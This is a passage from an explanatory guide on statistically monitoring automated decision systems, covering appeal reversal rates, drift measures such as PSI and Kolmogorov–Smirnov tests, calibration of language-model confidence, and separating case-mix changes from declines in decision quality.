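All these delays are counted in appeals, which themselves take time to file and decide. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to issue a decision. Suppose Rule A's decisions get worse on 1 April, parties take 30 days to appeal, and the insurer's reviewers also take 65 days. The first affected rulings arrive in early July, and the alarm goes off after another 18 days of rulings, about 113 days after the decisions got worse. By then, the system has refused nearly 10,000 more requests under Rule A. A faster statistical test could save only a few of those days.

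*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same obstacle in medicine, where the true outcomes needed to check a model are often late, expensive or missing.

Early appeals may also differ from late ones. Suppose that of Rule A's 800 appeals, reviewers settle 300 within a month, mostly cases where the party simply sends the missing form:

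| | Appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled within a month | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Settled later | 500 | 70 | 14% |
| All | 800 | 160 | 20% |

After one month, every new cohort has a reversal rate of about 30%. An analyst who compared that with the final rate of 20% would raise a false alarm every quarter. Comparing it with the rates of earlier cohorts at the same age avoids this, and here gives alarm limits of 22% to 38%.

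Even this comparison fails if the reviewers change their pace. If they hired more staff and settled 450 appeals in the first month, the extra 150 would come from the harder group. At a 14% reversal rate, those would add 21 reversals and lower the first month's rate to 24.7%, even though no decision had changed. The operator should also track how long appeals take.

Past figures can change too. Appeals Centre Europe notes that some monthly counts in its latest report differ from those in the previous one, because it reclassifies disputes as eligible or ineligible after talking to the platforms. An operator that saves a dated copy of its figures each month can tell a revision from a real change.

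### Variation beyond chance

The formulas so far assume that appeals are independent, but real appeals come in clusters. One law firm may file 50 nearly identical appeals, and one reviewer may decide them all the same way. Just 14 reversals in a row would push the cumulative sum from zero past 5.4, so a single batch could set off the alarm. It's usually best to count such a batch as one appeal.

Reversal rates also depend on who appeals. When three civil society organisations disputed platforms' decisions to leave posts up, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 84% of the decisions disputed by one of them, digiQ, and 67% and 64% for the other two. The overall reversal rate will therefore be higher in months when digiQ files more of the disputes.

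Statisticians call variation beyond chance overdispersion. In the heart surgery data that Pavlou and colleagues analysed, the variance between 41 hospitals was 4.39 times what chance would produce, even after they adjusted for how ill the patients were. Several hospitals fell outside limits that did not account for this. When the researchers widened the limits by a factor of √4.39, or about 2.1, only one hospital remained above them and one below.

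The statistician Laney's method makes the same correction for control charts. Suppose Rule A's rates over eight quarters were 18%, 21%, 25%, 20%, 17%, 19%, 22% and 18%. The average change between consecutive quarters is 3.4 points. With 800 appeals a quarter, chance alone would produce an average change of 1.6 points. The ratio is about 2.15, so the insurer multiplies the width of its limits by that amount and gets 10.9% to 29.1%. The 25% quarter, which was outside the old limits, now falls within them.

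Sources disagree about how readily to widen the limits. According to *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, Laney recommends using the adjusted chart by default because it is almost identical to the ordinary one when there is no extra variation. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* recommends statistical correction only as a last resort, because extra variation is a sign that the analyst has missed something.

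Some evidence supports the second view. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, studied 88 Dutch intensive care units over 11 years. Of 877 yearly results, only four were above the widest limits, which included a correction for overdispersion. But death rates still differed among units within the narrowest limits. For the same kind of patient, the odds of dying differed by about 13% between a typical pair of units. Some units stayed in the upper part of the funnel year after year without being labelled outliers.

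An operator can calculate Laney's ratio for every rule and investigate any rule whose ratio is well above 1. If the cause is one law firm or one lenient reviewer, tracking those appeals separately will help more than widening the limits. Wider limits make sense when nobody can explain the variation.

### Hundreds of rules at once

A large insurer or platform may have 300 rules. If it tests each one every quarter at the 5% level, it should expect about 15 alarms a quarter even if nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 300. That makes even one false alarm unlikely, but the tests will miss many real changes.

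A compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the rules by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a rise at least as large. It compares the p-value at rank r with r × q ÷ 300, where q is the largest acceptable share of false alarms. With q = 10%:

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | Flagged? |
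|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00033 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.00067 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.00100 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0012 | 0.00133 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.00167 | No |

The operator finds the last rule in the ranking that meets its cut-off, then flags that rule and every rule ranked above it. The rule at rank 3 misses its cut-off but is still flagged because the rule at rank 4 meets its cut-off. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would flag only the first rule.

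The choice of method also affects the number of alarms in real data. In *Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units*, ordinary 95% limits flagged 15 units as unusually good or bad. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% left seven, all with high mortality.

The procedure works for a quarterly report but not for alarms that can go off at any time. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that any chart that occasionally raises false alarms will eventually raise one, so if no rule has changed and the operator waits for the first alarm, every rule flagged is a false alarm. An operator can avoid this with the bets described earlier, in which the stake is divided among the possible starting points. If nothing changes, those bets will probably never raise an alarm. They still detect real changes, but they take longer to detect late ones. Dandapanthula and Ramdas's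 main method detects late changes faster, but it lets the permitted share of false alarms grow in proportion to how long the operator expects to monitor.

This method keeps a running bet for each rule. For 300 rules checked weekly for a year, with at most 10% of alarms false on average, a single rule needs a stake of

300 × 52 ÷ 0.10 = 156,000

If ten rules stand out together, each needs only a tenth of that. The rules don't have to be independent, but each bet must stay fair for someone who can see the results for all the other rules. When the reversal rate rises from 20% to 30%, reaching a stake of 156,000 takes roughly 420 appeals, compared with 160 for a cumulative sum on one rule. Methods with stricter guarantees are slower still. Halme and Koivunen describe some that cap the share of alarms that are false at every point in time. These methods raise the threshold as monitoring goes on,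 so a late change can take a very long time to detect.

Most rules will never have 420 appeals in a year. The operator can pool related rules, such as all those about missing documents, and chart their combined reversal rate. Pooling makes a fault in one rule harder to see, but a chart of that rule alone, at 20 appeals a quarter, probably wouldn't have shown it either.

### A separate chart for the appeal rate

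The reversal rate doesn't show how many people appealed, so the appeal rate needs its own chart. The insurer can update this chart as soon as an appeal arrives, without waiting for a ruling. The chart is also more precise, because its denominator is every refusal. With 8,000 refusals under Rule A and an expected appeal rate of 10%, the limits are 9.0% and 11.0%.

The number of appeals often changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of decisions. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. During that year, it began accepting disputes about Instagram and about suspended accounts, and organisations began submitting disputes in large numbers.

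Here are three things that could happen to Rule A, with 8,000 refusals each time:

| | Appeals | Appeal rate | Reversed | Reversal rate | Reversals per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal quarter | 800 | 10% | 160 | 20% | 2.0% |
| Simpler appeal form | 1,200 | 15% | 192 | 16% | 2.4% |
| Harder appeal form | 400 | 5% | 120 | 30% | 1.5% |
| More wrong refusals | 960 | 12% | 288 | 30% | 3.6% |

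The harder form and the wrong refusals both raise the reversal rate to 30%, so the cumulative sum would respond to both in the same way. The appeal chart distinguishes them, because appeals fall with the harder form and rise with the wrong refusals. When appeals fall and the reversal rate rises, people with weaker cases have probably given up, so the operator should check whether appealing has become more difficult. The simpler form lowers the reversal rate, as in the earlier example with Rule B, but the appeal chart would show the jump in appeals.

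A rise in both the appeal rate and the reversal rate is the most worrying pattern, but it can happen even when the system is making no more mistakes than before. If an organisation as successful as digiQ began helping patients appeal, for example, it might win cases that patients would previously have let drop, and both rates would rise. If the insurer records who filed each appeal, it can recalculate both rates without that organisation's cases and see whether the rise remains.

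## Detecting shifts in outcomes and confidence scores before appeals arrive

The rise in reversals under Rule A took about 113 days to show up in appeals, but a system's outputs are available on the day it decides. Suppose a benefits agency's system decides 500 claims a day and normally approves 66% of them. With limits of three standard errors, a day's approval rate would rarely fall below 59.6% by chance. If the underlying rate dropped to 58%, the daily rate would be below that limit on about three days in four, so the agency would probably notice within two days, though it still wouldn't know whether the decisions had become worse.

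### Four daily signals

| Signal | What a change could mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims refused | Fewer valid claims, or a stricter system | Extra wrong refusals that extra wrong approvals cancel out |
| Rules cited | Different cases, or a rule that the system has begun to misapply | A rule applied to the wrong people at the usual rate |
| Confidence scores | Unfamiliar cases, or a new model version | Confident mistakes |
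| Staff overrides | Worse decisions, or stricter staff | Mistakes that staff approve without reading |

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists similar signals for fraud detection and lending, where the true outcome may take months or years to emerge. Each of these signals also misses some kinds of problems.

The override rate is probably the hardest measure to interpret. If staff changed 5% of the system's decisions in March and 1% in April, the system may have improved, or staff may have approved decisions without reading them because of a backlog. Giving staff old cases with known errors can settle this, as it does for auditors. If staff no longer catch the errors, the fall in overrides points to weaker review.

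When a language model writes the reasons for each decision, a monitor can also check that text for shifts. One of Zhou and colleagues' monitors uses a language model to suggest what may have changed in the text, then tests those suggestions on new documents. As few as 30 documents from before the change were enough to keep false alarms under control.

### The population stability index

Operators often summarise a shift in scores with the population stability index (PSI). Banks use it to check whether current customers still resemble those in the data behind a credit model, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). The operator sorts the scores into bands, compares each band's share of decisions before and after, and adds up

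(after − before) × ln(after ÷ before)

For the agency's confidence scores, the calculation might look like this:

| Confidence | Before | After | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 0.7) | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Medium (0.7 to 0.9) | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| High (above 0.9) | 60% | 45% | 0.043 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.120 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.10 as little change and 0.25 or more as significant change. Other versions put the upper cut-off at 0.2, including the one in *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI. A PSI of 0.12 is a minor or moderate change under either version.

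The rule of thumb ignores the number of decisions. Two small samples will differ by chance even if nothing has changed, and the PSI will be above zero. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, gives a threshold that chance alone exceeds about 5% of the time, which Yurdakul and Naranjo derived:

threshold = (1/n + 1/m) × c

Here n and m are the numbers of decisions before and after, and c depends on the number of bands. With three bands, c is 5.99. With 100 decisions in each period, the threshold is then 0.12, so a PSI of 0.12 is borderline. With 1,000 in each, the threshold is 0.012, and the same PSI is ten times that, too large to put down to chance. More bands raise the threshold. With ten bands and 100 decisions in each period, it is 0.338, so a PSI of 0.3 could easily be noise.

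Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, shows that a fixed PSI cut-off of 0.2 can raise false alarms when samples are small. Singh drew daily batches at random from a single census dataset, so every alarm was false. With 50 cases a day, the PSI exceeded the cut-off on all 30 days. It did so on 29 days with 100 cases, on between one and two days on average with 200, and on none with 300.

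With large samples, a fixed PSI cut-off can miss changes that matter. The fall in approvals from 66% to 58% means 40 more refusals a day for the agency, but it gives a PSI of only 0.027, which counts as little change under the rule of thumb.

Rare categories also strongly affect the PSI. If a rule's share of refusals rises from 0.5% to 8%, the rule adds 0.21 to the PSI. A fall from 60% to 52.5% is also a change of 7.5 points, but it adds only 0.01. If a category is empty in one period, the PSI becomes infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares the PSI with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that can't exceed 0.69 but is less sensitive to shifts.

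### Chi-square and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

The chi-square test compares the number of decisions in each band with the number expected if both periods had the same proportions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test puts the scores in order and finds the largest gap between the two periods' cumulative shares. Before the change, 40% of the agency's scores were medium or low, and afterwards 55% were, so the gap is 0.15.

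| Measure | Result, 100 decisions per period | 5% threshold | Result, 1,000 per period | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.012 |
| Chi-square | 5.9 | 6.0 | 58.6 | 6.0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The PSI and the chi-square test nearly always give the same result when the PSI has the right threshold. Both work for the rules cited in decisions, which have no natural order. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs ordered data, so it suits confidence scores, and it can use raw scores without grouping them into bands. In Singh's experiment, it raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size.

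Statistical tests have the opposite weakness to a fixed cut-off, because with enough data they detect changes too small to matter. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank has 100,000 customers in each period, and the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it detects a change that hardly anyone would care about.

Requiring both statistical significance and a minimum size therefore makes sense. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a measure of size that is easy to explain, the overlap. It is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each band, which for the agency's scores is 10% + 30% + 45% = 85%, so 15% of decisions would have to change bands to turn one distribution into the other. The agency might investigate a significant shift only if the overlap is below 95%. The fall in approvals would qualify, with an overlap of 92%.

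All these thresholds are for a single comparison. An agency that checks every day needs stricter ones, for the same reason as with reversal rates.

The agency also has to choose a reference period to compare each day with. Solozobov trained a model on loans from 2008 and compared every later year with that one. The PSI for the model's scores rose from 0.014 in 2009 to 1.029 in 2013, and the combined alarm stayed at its highest level from 2011 to 2018. An alarm that is always on is useless, but comparing each month only with the previous one would miss a slow decline. The agency could use both a recent reference period and a fixed one, and replace the fixed one after each full audit.

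### Estimating the share of valid claims

A fall in approvals doesn't have to mean that the system has changed. Suppose earlier audits showed that the agency's system approves 90% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones. If 70% of claims are valid, it approves

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%

If only 60% are valid, it approves

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

The agency can also run the calculation backwards, from approvals to valid claims:

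share valid = (share approved − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1)

If the system approves 58% of cases, the estimated share that should be approved is (0.58 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 60%. Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lipton, Wang and Smola extend it to any number of categories in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). The correction works even if the system is biased or badly calibrated, as long as its error rates are known and its outputs distinguish the categories.

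The method assumes that valid claims look the same as before and only their share has changed, and likewise for invalid claims. Machine-learning papers call this label shift. Under that assumption, the 90% and 10% stay fixed. But the same fall in approvals also fits a system that has become stricter:

| | Before | Fewer valid claims | Stricter system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 70% | 60% | 70% |
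| Valid claims approved | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Invalid claims approved | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All claims approved | 66% | 58% | 58% |
| Refusals that are wrong | 21% | 14% | 36% |

The last two columns have the same approval rate, but the share of refusals that are wrong has fallen by a third in one and risen by nearly three-quarters in the other.

The assumption can also fail when the system hasn't changed. Suppose it approves 95% of simple valid claims but only 70% of complicated ones, such as those from self-employed people. If complicated claims grow from 20% to 40% of valid claims, the system will approve 85% of valid claims instead of 90%. Approvals then fall to 62.5% of all claims, and the formula gives about 66% as the share of claims that are valid, when it is still 70%.

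Lipton and colleagues argue that label shift is a natural assumption when the outcome being predicted causes the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms. A wave of fraudulent claims that resemble earlier frauds might fit this description. Ordinary eligibility decisions fit it less well, because a household's income determines whether its claim is valid. If incomes change, valid claims may well look different.

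Confidence scores can help to test the assumption. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, estimate the share of each class from score bands, on the assumption that the scores within each class stay the same. Suppose the agency's audits gave these distributions:

| Confidence | Valid claims | Invalid claims | All claims, 70% valid | Expected if 60% valid | Observed |
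|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 24% | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Medium | 24% | 44% | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| High | 72% | 32% | 60% | 56% | 45% |

A fall in valid claims to 60% explains the drop in approvals but only a small part of the drop in confidence. No share of valid claims fits all three bands, so something else must have changed. A match in all three would have been reassuring, but it would not have proved that only the share of valid claims had changed.

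### Checking calibration by confidence band

To check calibration, the agency audits a random sample of decisions from each confidence band. Here reviewers have checked 200 in each:

| Confidence | Average score | Share right | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62% | 59% | 6.8 points |
| Medium | 82% | 75% | 6.0 points |
| High | 96% | 88% | 4.5 points |

The gap in the low band could be due to chance, but the system is overconfident in the other two. This matters most if the agency lets high-confidence decisions go out without human review. Going by the scores, 4% of those decisions are wrong, but the true figure is about 12%.

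The agency should repeat the check regularly, but 200 decisions per band will reveal only large changes. In the high band, the difference between two quarters has a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points. If the agency can't check every band more closely, it should probably concentrate on the high band, where a human reviewer is least likely to see mistakes.

### When a language model decides

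An operator can ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this number the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not match how often the model is right. Stated confidence is often too high and tends to cluster at round values such as 90% and 95%.

The PSI can be misleading when confidence scores cluster. Suppose the model assigns 95% to every decision in the high band, and after an update it assigns 90% to the same cases, which puts them below the band. The high band is then empty and the PSI is infinite, even if every decision is the same as before.

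It is more dangerous when accuracy falls but the distribution of confidence scores stays the same. An update could leave the shares of low-, medium- and high-confidence decisions at 10%, 30% and 60%, while the share of high-confidence decisions that are right falls from 88% to 80%. The PSI would be zero, but nearly five more decisions in every 100 would be wrong. The agency therefore needs a separate calibration table for each model version. It's also worth running a fixed set of old cases regularly, since a vendor can change a model without changing its name.

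Some vendors supply the probability that the model assigned to each word, including "refuse". This is a more direct measure than the confidence the model states, but it only measures how likely the model was to write that word. After the model writes three paragraphs in favour of refusal, the probability of "refuse" will be close to 100% whether or not those paragraphs are right.

Known error rates may not apply to a new model either. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) applied the correction used in the valid-claims formula to language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by subtracting the rate at which it accepts wrong answers from the rate at which it accepts correct ones. For the agency's system, this gap would be 90% − 10%, or 0.8. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a gap of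 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Using one model's error rates to correct the results for both could make the less accurate model appear better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

Language models can also give different answers to the same case, because they usually choose each word partly at random. Reducing the randomness helps but doesn't always remove the variation, since the provider's computers may not process a request exactly the same way each time. Suppose 10% of the agency's claims are borderline, and the model refuses each of those half the time. Two runs would disagree on 5% of all claims. The daily share of refusals would look stable even though people with identical claims got different answers.

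The agency can measure this by running, for example, 200 cases five times each. It could also issue the majority decision of five runs. For a claim that the model refuses in 30% of single runs, this lowers the chance of a refusal to 16%. Agreement among the runs can also serve as a confidence score, but it needs the same calibration check, because a model that misreads a rule may misread it every time.

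### Estimating errors without new labels

In machine learning, a label is the right answer for a case, such as an auditor's finding that a refusal was wrong. Several methods estimate the current error rate from old labelled decisions and new unlabelled ones.

The simplest estimate of overall accuracy uses the calibration table. It assumes that decisions in the three confidence bands are still right 59%, 75% and 88% of the time. When the bands' shares of all decisions shift from 10%, 30% and 60% to 20%, 35% and 45%, estimated accuracy falls from 81.2% to 77.7%. The agency can calculate this the same day, but the estimate is reliable only if the old table is still accurate.

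Another method, importance weighting, gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the current ones. The invented insurer's audit found that 3% of refusals under Rule A and 12% under Rule B were wrong. If Rule B grew from 20% to 40% of refusals, the estimated error rate would rise from 4.8% to

0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 12% = 6.6%

The weights can depend on many features of a case. The method assumes that decisions on cases with the same recorded features are wrong as often as before.

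That assumption can fail because of a fault in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a model that predicts which users will cancel a music streaming subscription. When users really did become less active, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of performance from 0 to 1, to within 0.01 on average. When the researchers instead simulated a database fault that recorded half the users as inactive, the average error rose to 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that performance hadn't changed.

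A second method, optimal transport, assumes that the recorded data have changed but the right answers haven't. It did well after the database fault (an error of 0.05) and badly when users' behaviour changed (0.41). Neither method did well when both happened together. A benefits agency could face the same problem if more claims arrived with an income of zero, since more people might have lost their jobs or a link to the tax records might have broken. The agency should check the link before trusting either estimate.

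The agency could also have a second model flag mistakes, as in prediction-powered estimation but without the human sample. The model's count can then be far from the true number of mistakes, and a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence that mistakes are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the problem types in a system that handles customer transactions. If a judge catches a fifth of the mistakes and raises no false alarms, a flag rate of 10% means that half the decisions are wrong.

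When mistakes are rare, false alarms matter more, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. If 0.5% of posts break a rule, and a model flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, it flags about 1.4% of all posts, nearly three times the share that actually break the rule.

### When the right answer changes

None of these methods can detect a change in which decisions are correct if the inputs and outputs look the same. Suppose a court rules that the agency must no longer count a partner's earnings as income. The next day, the system receives the same kinds of claims and refuses 170 of them, as usual, with the usual scores, even though 50 of those refusals are now wrong.

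Monitors of outcomes and confidence scores are calculated from the claims and the system's responses to them. If the correct decision for a type of claim changes but the claims and responses don't, the monitors' results can't change except by chance. Machine-learning papers call this kind of change concept drift.

Solozobov tested this on 1.37 million loans. In one test, Solozobov switched the outcomes of up to a quarter of each year's loans between repaid and defaulted, but left the applications unchanged. All the monitors gave exactly the same readings in all ten years. In another test, Solozobov altered the applications as well, and the monitors responded to the altered applications but not to the switched outcomes.

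Staff overrides are a partial exception, because staff may know about the court's decision and start correcting the system. Audits and appeals can also reveal the problem if the reviewers apply the new rule. Appeals would take months, so the agency shouldn't wait for them. It can keep a list of court rulings, new laws and policy changes, and audit the affected decisions as soon as a change takes effect.

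*Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a similar problem. One group of patients came from a source whose labelling standard lacked one of the categories. The statistical methods the researchers tried did not reveal this, and they had to learn it from the documentation.

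## Separating a change in case mix from a change in decision quality

When one of these charts or monitors raises an alarm, the operator still has to find out whether the decisions got worse or the cases changed. In the invented insurer's first quarter, 80% of refusals came under Rule A (missing documents) and 20% under Rule B (medical need), and reviewers reversed 28% of all appeals. In the second quarter, refusals split evenly between the rules:

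| | Refusals | Appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Rule B | 5,000 | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Both rules | 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

The pooled reversal rate rises from 28% to 40% only because Rule B makes up a larger share of the appeals. Neither rule's own reversal rate has changed.

The change in case mix still does harm. At the error rates from the insurer's audit (3% for Rule A and 12% for Rule B), an even split between the rules means 750 wrong refusals in the quarter instead of 480. Sending more medical-need cases to a human might help, but looking for a fault in the latest software update would waste time.

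### Splitting the rise in two

Now suppose Rule A's reversal rate also rises, from 20% to 26%. Reviewers reverse 130 of its 500 appeals, and the pooled rate is 43%, 15 points higher than in the first quarter. To split the rise, the insurer calculates two amounts for each rule and adds them up:

- case-mix effect = (new share − old share) × average of the old and new reversal rates
- rate effect = (new rate − old rate) × average of the old and new shares

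The shares are shares of appeals.

| | Share of appeals | Reversal rate | Case-mix effect | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 80% → 50% | 20% → 26% | −0.3 × 23 = −6.9 | 6 × 0.65 = 3.9 |
| Rule B | 20% → 50% | 60% → 60% | 0.3 × 60 = 18.0 | 0 |
| Total, in points | | | 11.1 | 3.9 |

Case mix accounts for 11.1 of the 15 points and Rule A's higher rate for 3.9. Demographers call this the Kitagawa decomposition.

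The formula uses averages because the split otherwise depends on which change the insurer applies first. Applying the change in mix first attributes 12 points to case mix and 3 to the rates. The opposite order attributes 10.2 points to case mix and 4.8 to the rates. Averaging the two orders gives 11.1 and 3.9. None of these splits is the single correct one, so the insurer should choose one method and use it consistently.

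Chance affects the split too. Rule A's rise of 6 points has a margin of error of 4.7 points, so it's probably real. The overall rate effect is 3.9 points with a margin of 4.2, so it could be zero. This is because Rule B's rate could also have moved a few points without showing up in the sample. Since the total can be less certain than one of its parts, it's worth looking at each rule separately.

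The mix of appeals can also change while the mix of refusals stays the same. Suppose the insurer had again refused 8,000 requests under Rule A and 2,000 under Rule B, but a patients' group had persuaded more people to appeal under Rule B, raising its appeal rate from 10% to 40%. Each rule would then have 800 appeals, and the pooled reversal rate would again be 40% (640 ÷ 1,600). The formula would attribute the rise to case mix, although only the appeal rate under Rule B had changed. The insurer can tell the two situations apart by checking the appeal rate for each rule.

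### Standardising to a fixed case mix

For a chart that covers many quarters, it's easier to standardise. The insurer keeps the first quarter's mix and applies each new quarter's rates to it:

standardised rate = 0.8 × Rule A's rate + 0.2 × Rule B's rate

If neither rule's rate moves, the result is 28%, whatever the actual mix. With Rule A at 26%, it is 32.8%.

The size of the change depends on the standard mix used. With an even mix, the standardised rate would rise from 40% to 43%, or 3 points instead of 4.8. An insurer that adopts a new standard mix therefore has to recalculate the rates for earlier quarters.

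Rules with few appeals can make the standardised rate unstable. With the first quarter's 800 and 200 appeals, the margin of error is 2.6 points. If only ten people appealed under Rule B, those ten cases would still have a weight of 20%, and the margin would grow to 6.5 points.

The chart for each rule remains necessary because a standardised rate can also stay flat while the rates for individual rules move in opposite directions. If Rule A's rate rose to 26% and Rule B's fell to 36%, the standardised rate would still be 28%.

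### Shifts within a rule

Rule A's rise to 26% looks like a decline in quality, but it could be a case-mix shift on a smaller scale. Some applicants fill in an online form, while others post documents that the insurer scans. Suppose the appeals under Rule A break down like this:

| | Appeals, first quarter | Appeals, second quarter | Reversal rate, both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online forms | 640 | 280 | 15% |
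| Scanned documents | 160 | 220 | 40% |
| All of Rule A | 800 | 500 | 20%, then 26% |

The reversal rate has not risen for either kind of form. The overall rate rose because scanned documents, which have the higher reversal rate, grew from 20% to 44% of the appeals. A rule's overall rate can also stay the same while decisions on one group of cases get worse, if an easier group grows enough to offset the change.

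The insurer could divide the appeals further by hospital or language, but each division leaves fewer appeals in each group. It's best to choose a few divisions in advance, based on facts that were fixed before the system received the case, such as how the documents arrived. Confidence scores are a poor choice because a bad update could make the system both less confident and less accurate. More cases would then fall into the low-confidence group, and the formula would count part of the decline in accuracy as a change in case mix.

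The rule a decision cites has the same weakness, because the system chooses it. Refusals under Rule B may have grown from 2,000 to 5,000 because more people asked for doubtful treatments, or because the system became stricter about medical need. The insurer can't tell which from reversal rates, however finely it divides them.

### Replaying old cases

In a replay test, the operator runs stored cases through the current system and compares the answers with the earlier ones. If the old system still works, the operator can also run new cases through it. Suppose a housing agency updated its system on 1 July, and the refusal rate rose from 30% in June to 38% in July:

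| Refusal rate | June's cases | July's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 30% | 36% |
| New system | 31% | 38% |

The refusal rate rose 8 points, from 30% in June to 38% in July. The old system would have refused 36% of July's cases, so the change in cases accounts for 6 of those points. The new system refuses 31% of June's cases, so the change in system accounts for 1 point. The remaining point is an interaction, because the update adds 2 points to the refusal rate on July's cases but only 1 on June's. For instance, the update may have made the system stricter about a kind of claim that became more common in July.

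A small net change can conceal many changed decisions. If June had 10,000 cases, the comparison might look like this:

| | New system refuses | New system approves |
|---|---|---|
| Old system refuses | 2,700 | 300 |
| Old system approves | 400 | 6,600 |

The refusal rate rose by one point, but 700 people got a different answer. If a language model makes the decisions, the agency should also run the old system twice on the same cases to see how many of these differences are random.

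Reviewers need to read only the 700 cases to find out which system makes fewer mistakes on June's cases, since the two systems are either both right or both wrong about the rest. If reviewers agree with the new system in 450 of the 700, the new system made 250 mistakes among them and the old one made 450. The new system would then be better, even though it refuses more people.

Without that review, replay shows only that the answers changed. The 6 points attributed to the cases could have arisen because more people applied who didn't qualify, or because both systems misread a kind of claim that was rare in June. Like monitoring outcomes and confidence scores, replay can't detect a change in the law that makes old answers wrong. It also leaves out staff who override the system, parties who decide whether to appeal, and reviewers who may have changed their standard.

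Replay can also miss faults in the live data. If a link to the tax records broke in July, a replay of June's stored cases would look normal because their incomes would still be right. July's cases would be stored with the wrong incomes, so the old system would refuse more of them too, and the fault would look like a change in the cases. Leest and colleagues propose logging such failures as they happen and reproducing them on old cases with known answers. The agency could delete incomes from June's cases at the rate recorded in July's log, run the system again, and see how many more mistakes it makes. In the researchers' experiments, modelling the data fault and the change in population together generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

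In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) study the similar question of how much performance on old cases can change when a model trained on newer cases replaces an earlier one. Their example is a hospital that updates its imaging model using images from another hospital's scanners. TRACE calculates an upper limit on the change by adding four amounts: how far each model's measured performance may be from its true performance (two amounts), how much the models' outputs differ, and how much the newer cases differ from the old ones. Comparing the outputs takes little work because it doesn't require the right answers. The four amounts are limits, so the true change can be much smaller than their sum, and they can't be read as shares of the change, unlike the 6, 1 and 1 points. TRACE also assumes that the right answer for a given case hasn't changed.

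### A sequence of checks

Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, puts the separation into a fixed order for banks. When a credit model gets worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones, the bank checks four explanations in turn:

1. Chance. The bank resamples its data to see whether the decline is larger than random variation.
2. A different mix of products or sales channels. It reweights the old loans to match the current mix.
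3. Different borrowers within each product. It reweights the old loans again, using the model's inputs.
4. A decline in the model itself, which is whatever remains.

The bank stops as soon as an explanation brings the remaining decline within its tolerance. This saves work but favours innocent explanations. If the insurer applied the same sequence with a tolerance of 5 points, the new mix would account for 12 of the 15 points, and the insurer would stop there because the remaining 3 were within the tolerance. It would never learn that Rule A's rate had risen by 6 points.

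### SHIFT

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, designed the SHIFT framework to find groups for whom a model has become much less accurate, even when its overall accuracy has barely changed. In their example, a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another could still be far less accurate for one group of patients.

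SHIFT starts from a formula like Wang's. With a loss of 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the change in the average loss is

(old error rates on new cases − old error rates on old cases) + (new error rates on new cases − old error rates on new cases)

The first bracket is the effect of a change in the case mix, and the second is the effect of a change in how cases relate to right answers. If reversal rates were used in place of error rates, the insurer's rise would split into 12 points from the first and 3 from the second.

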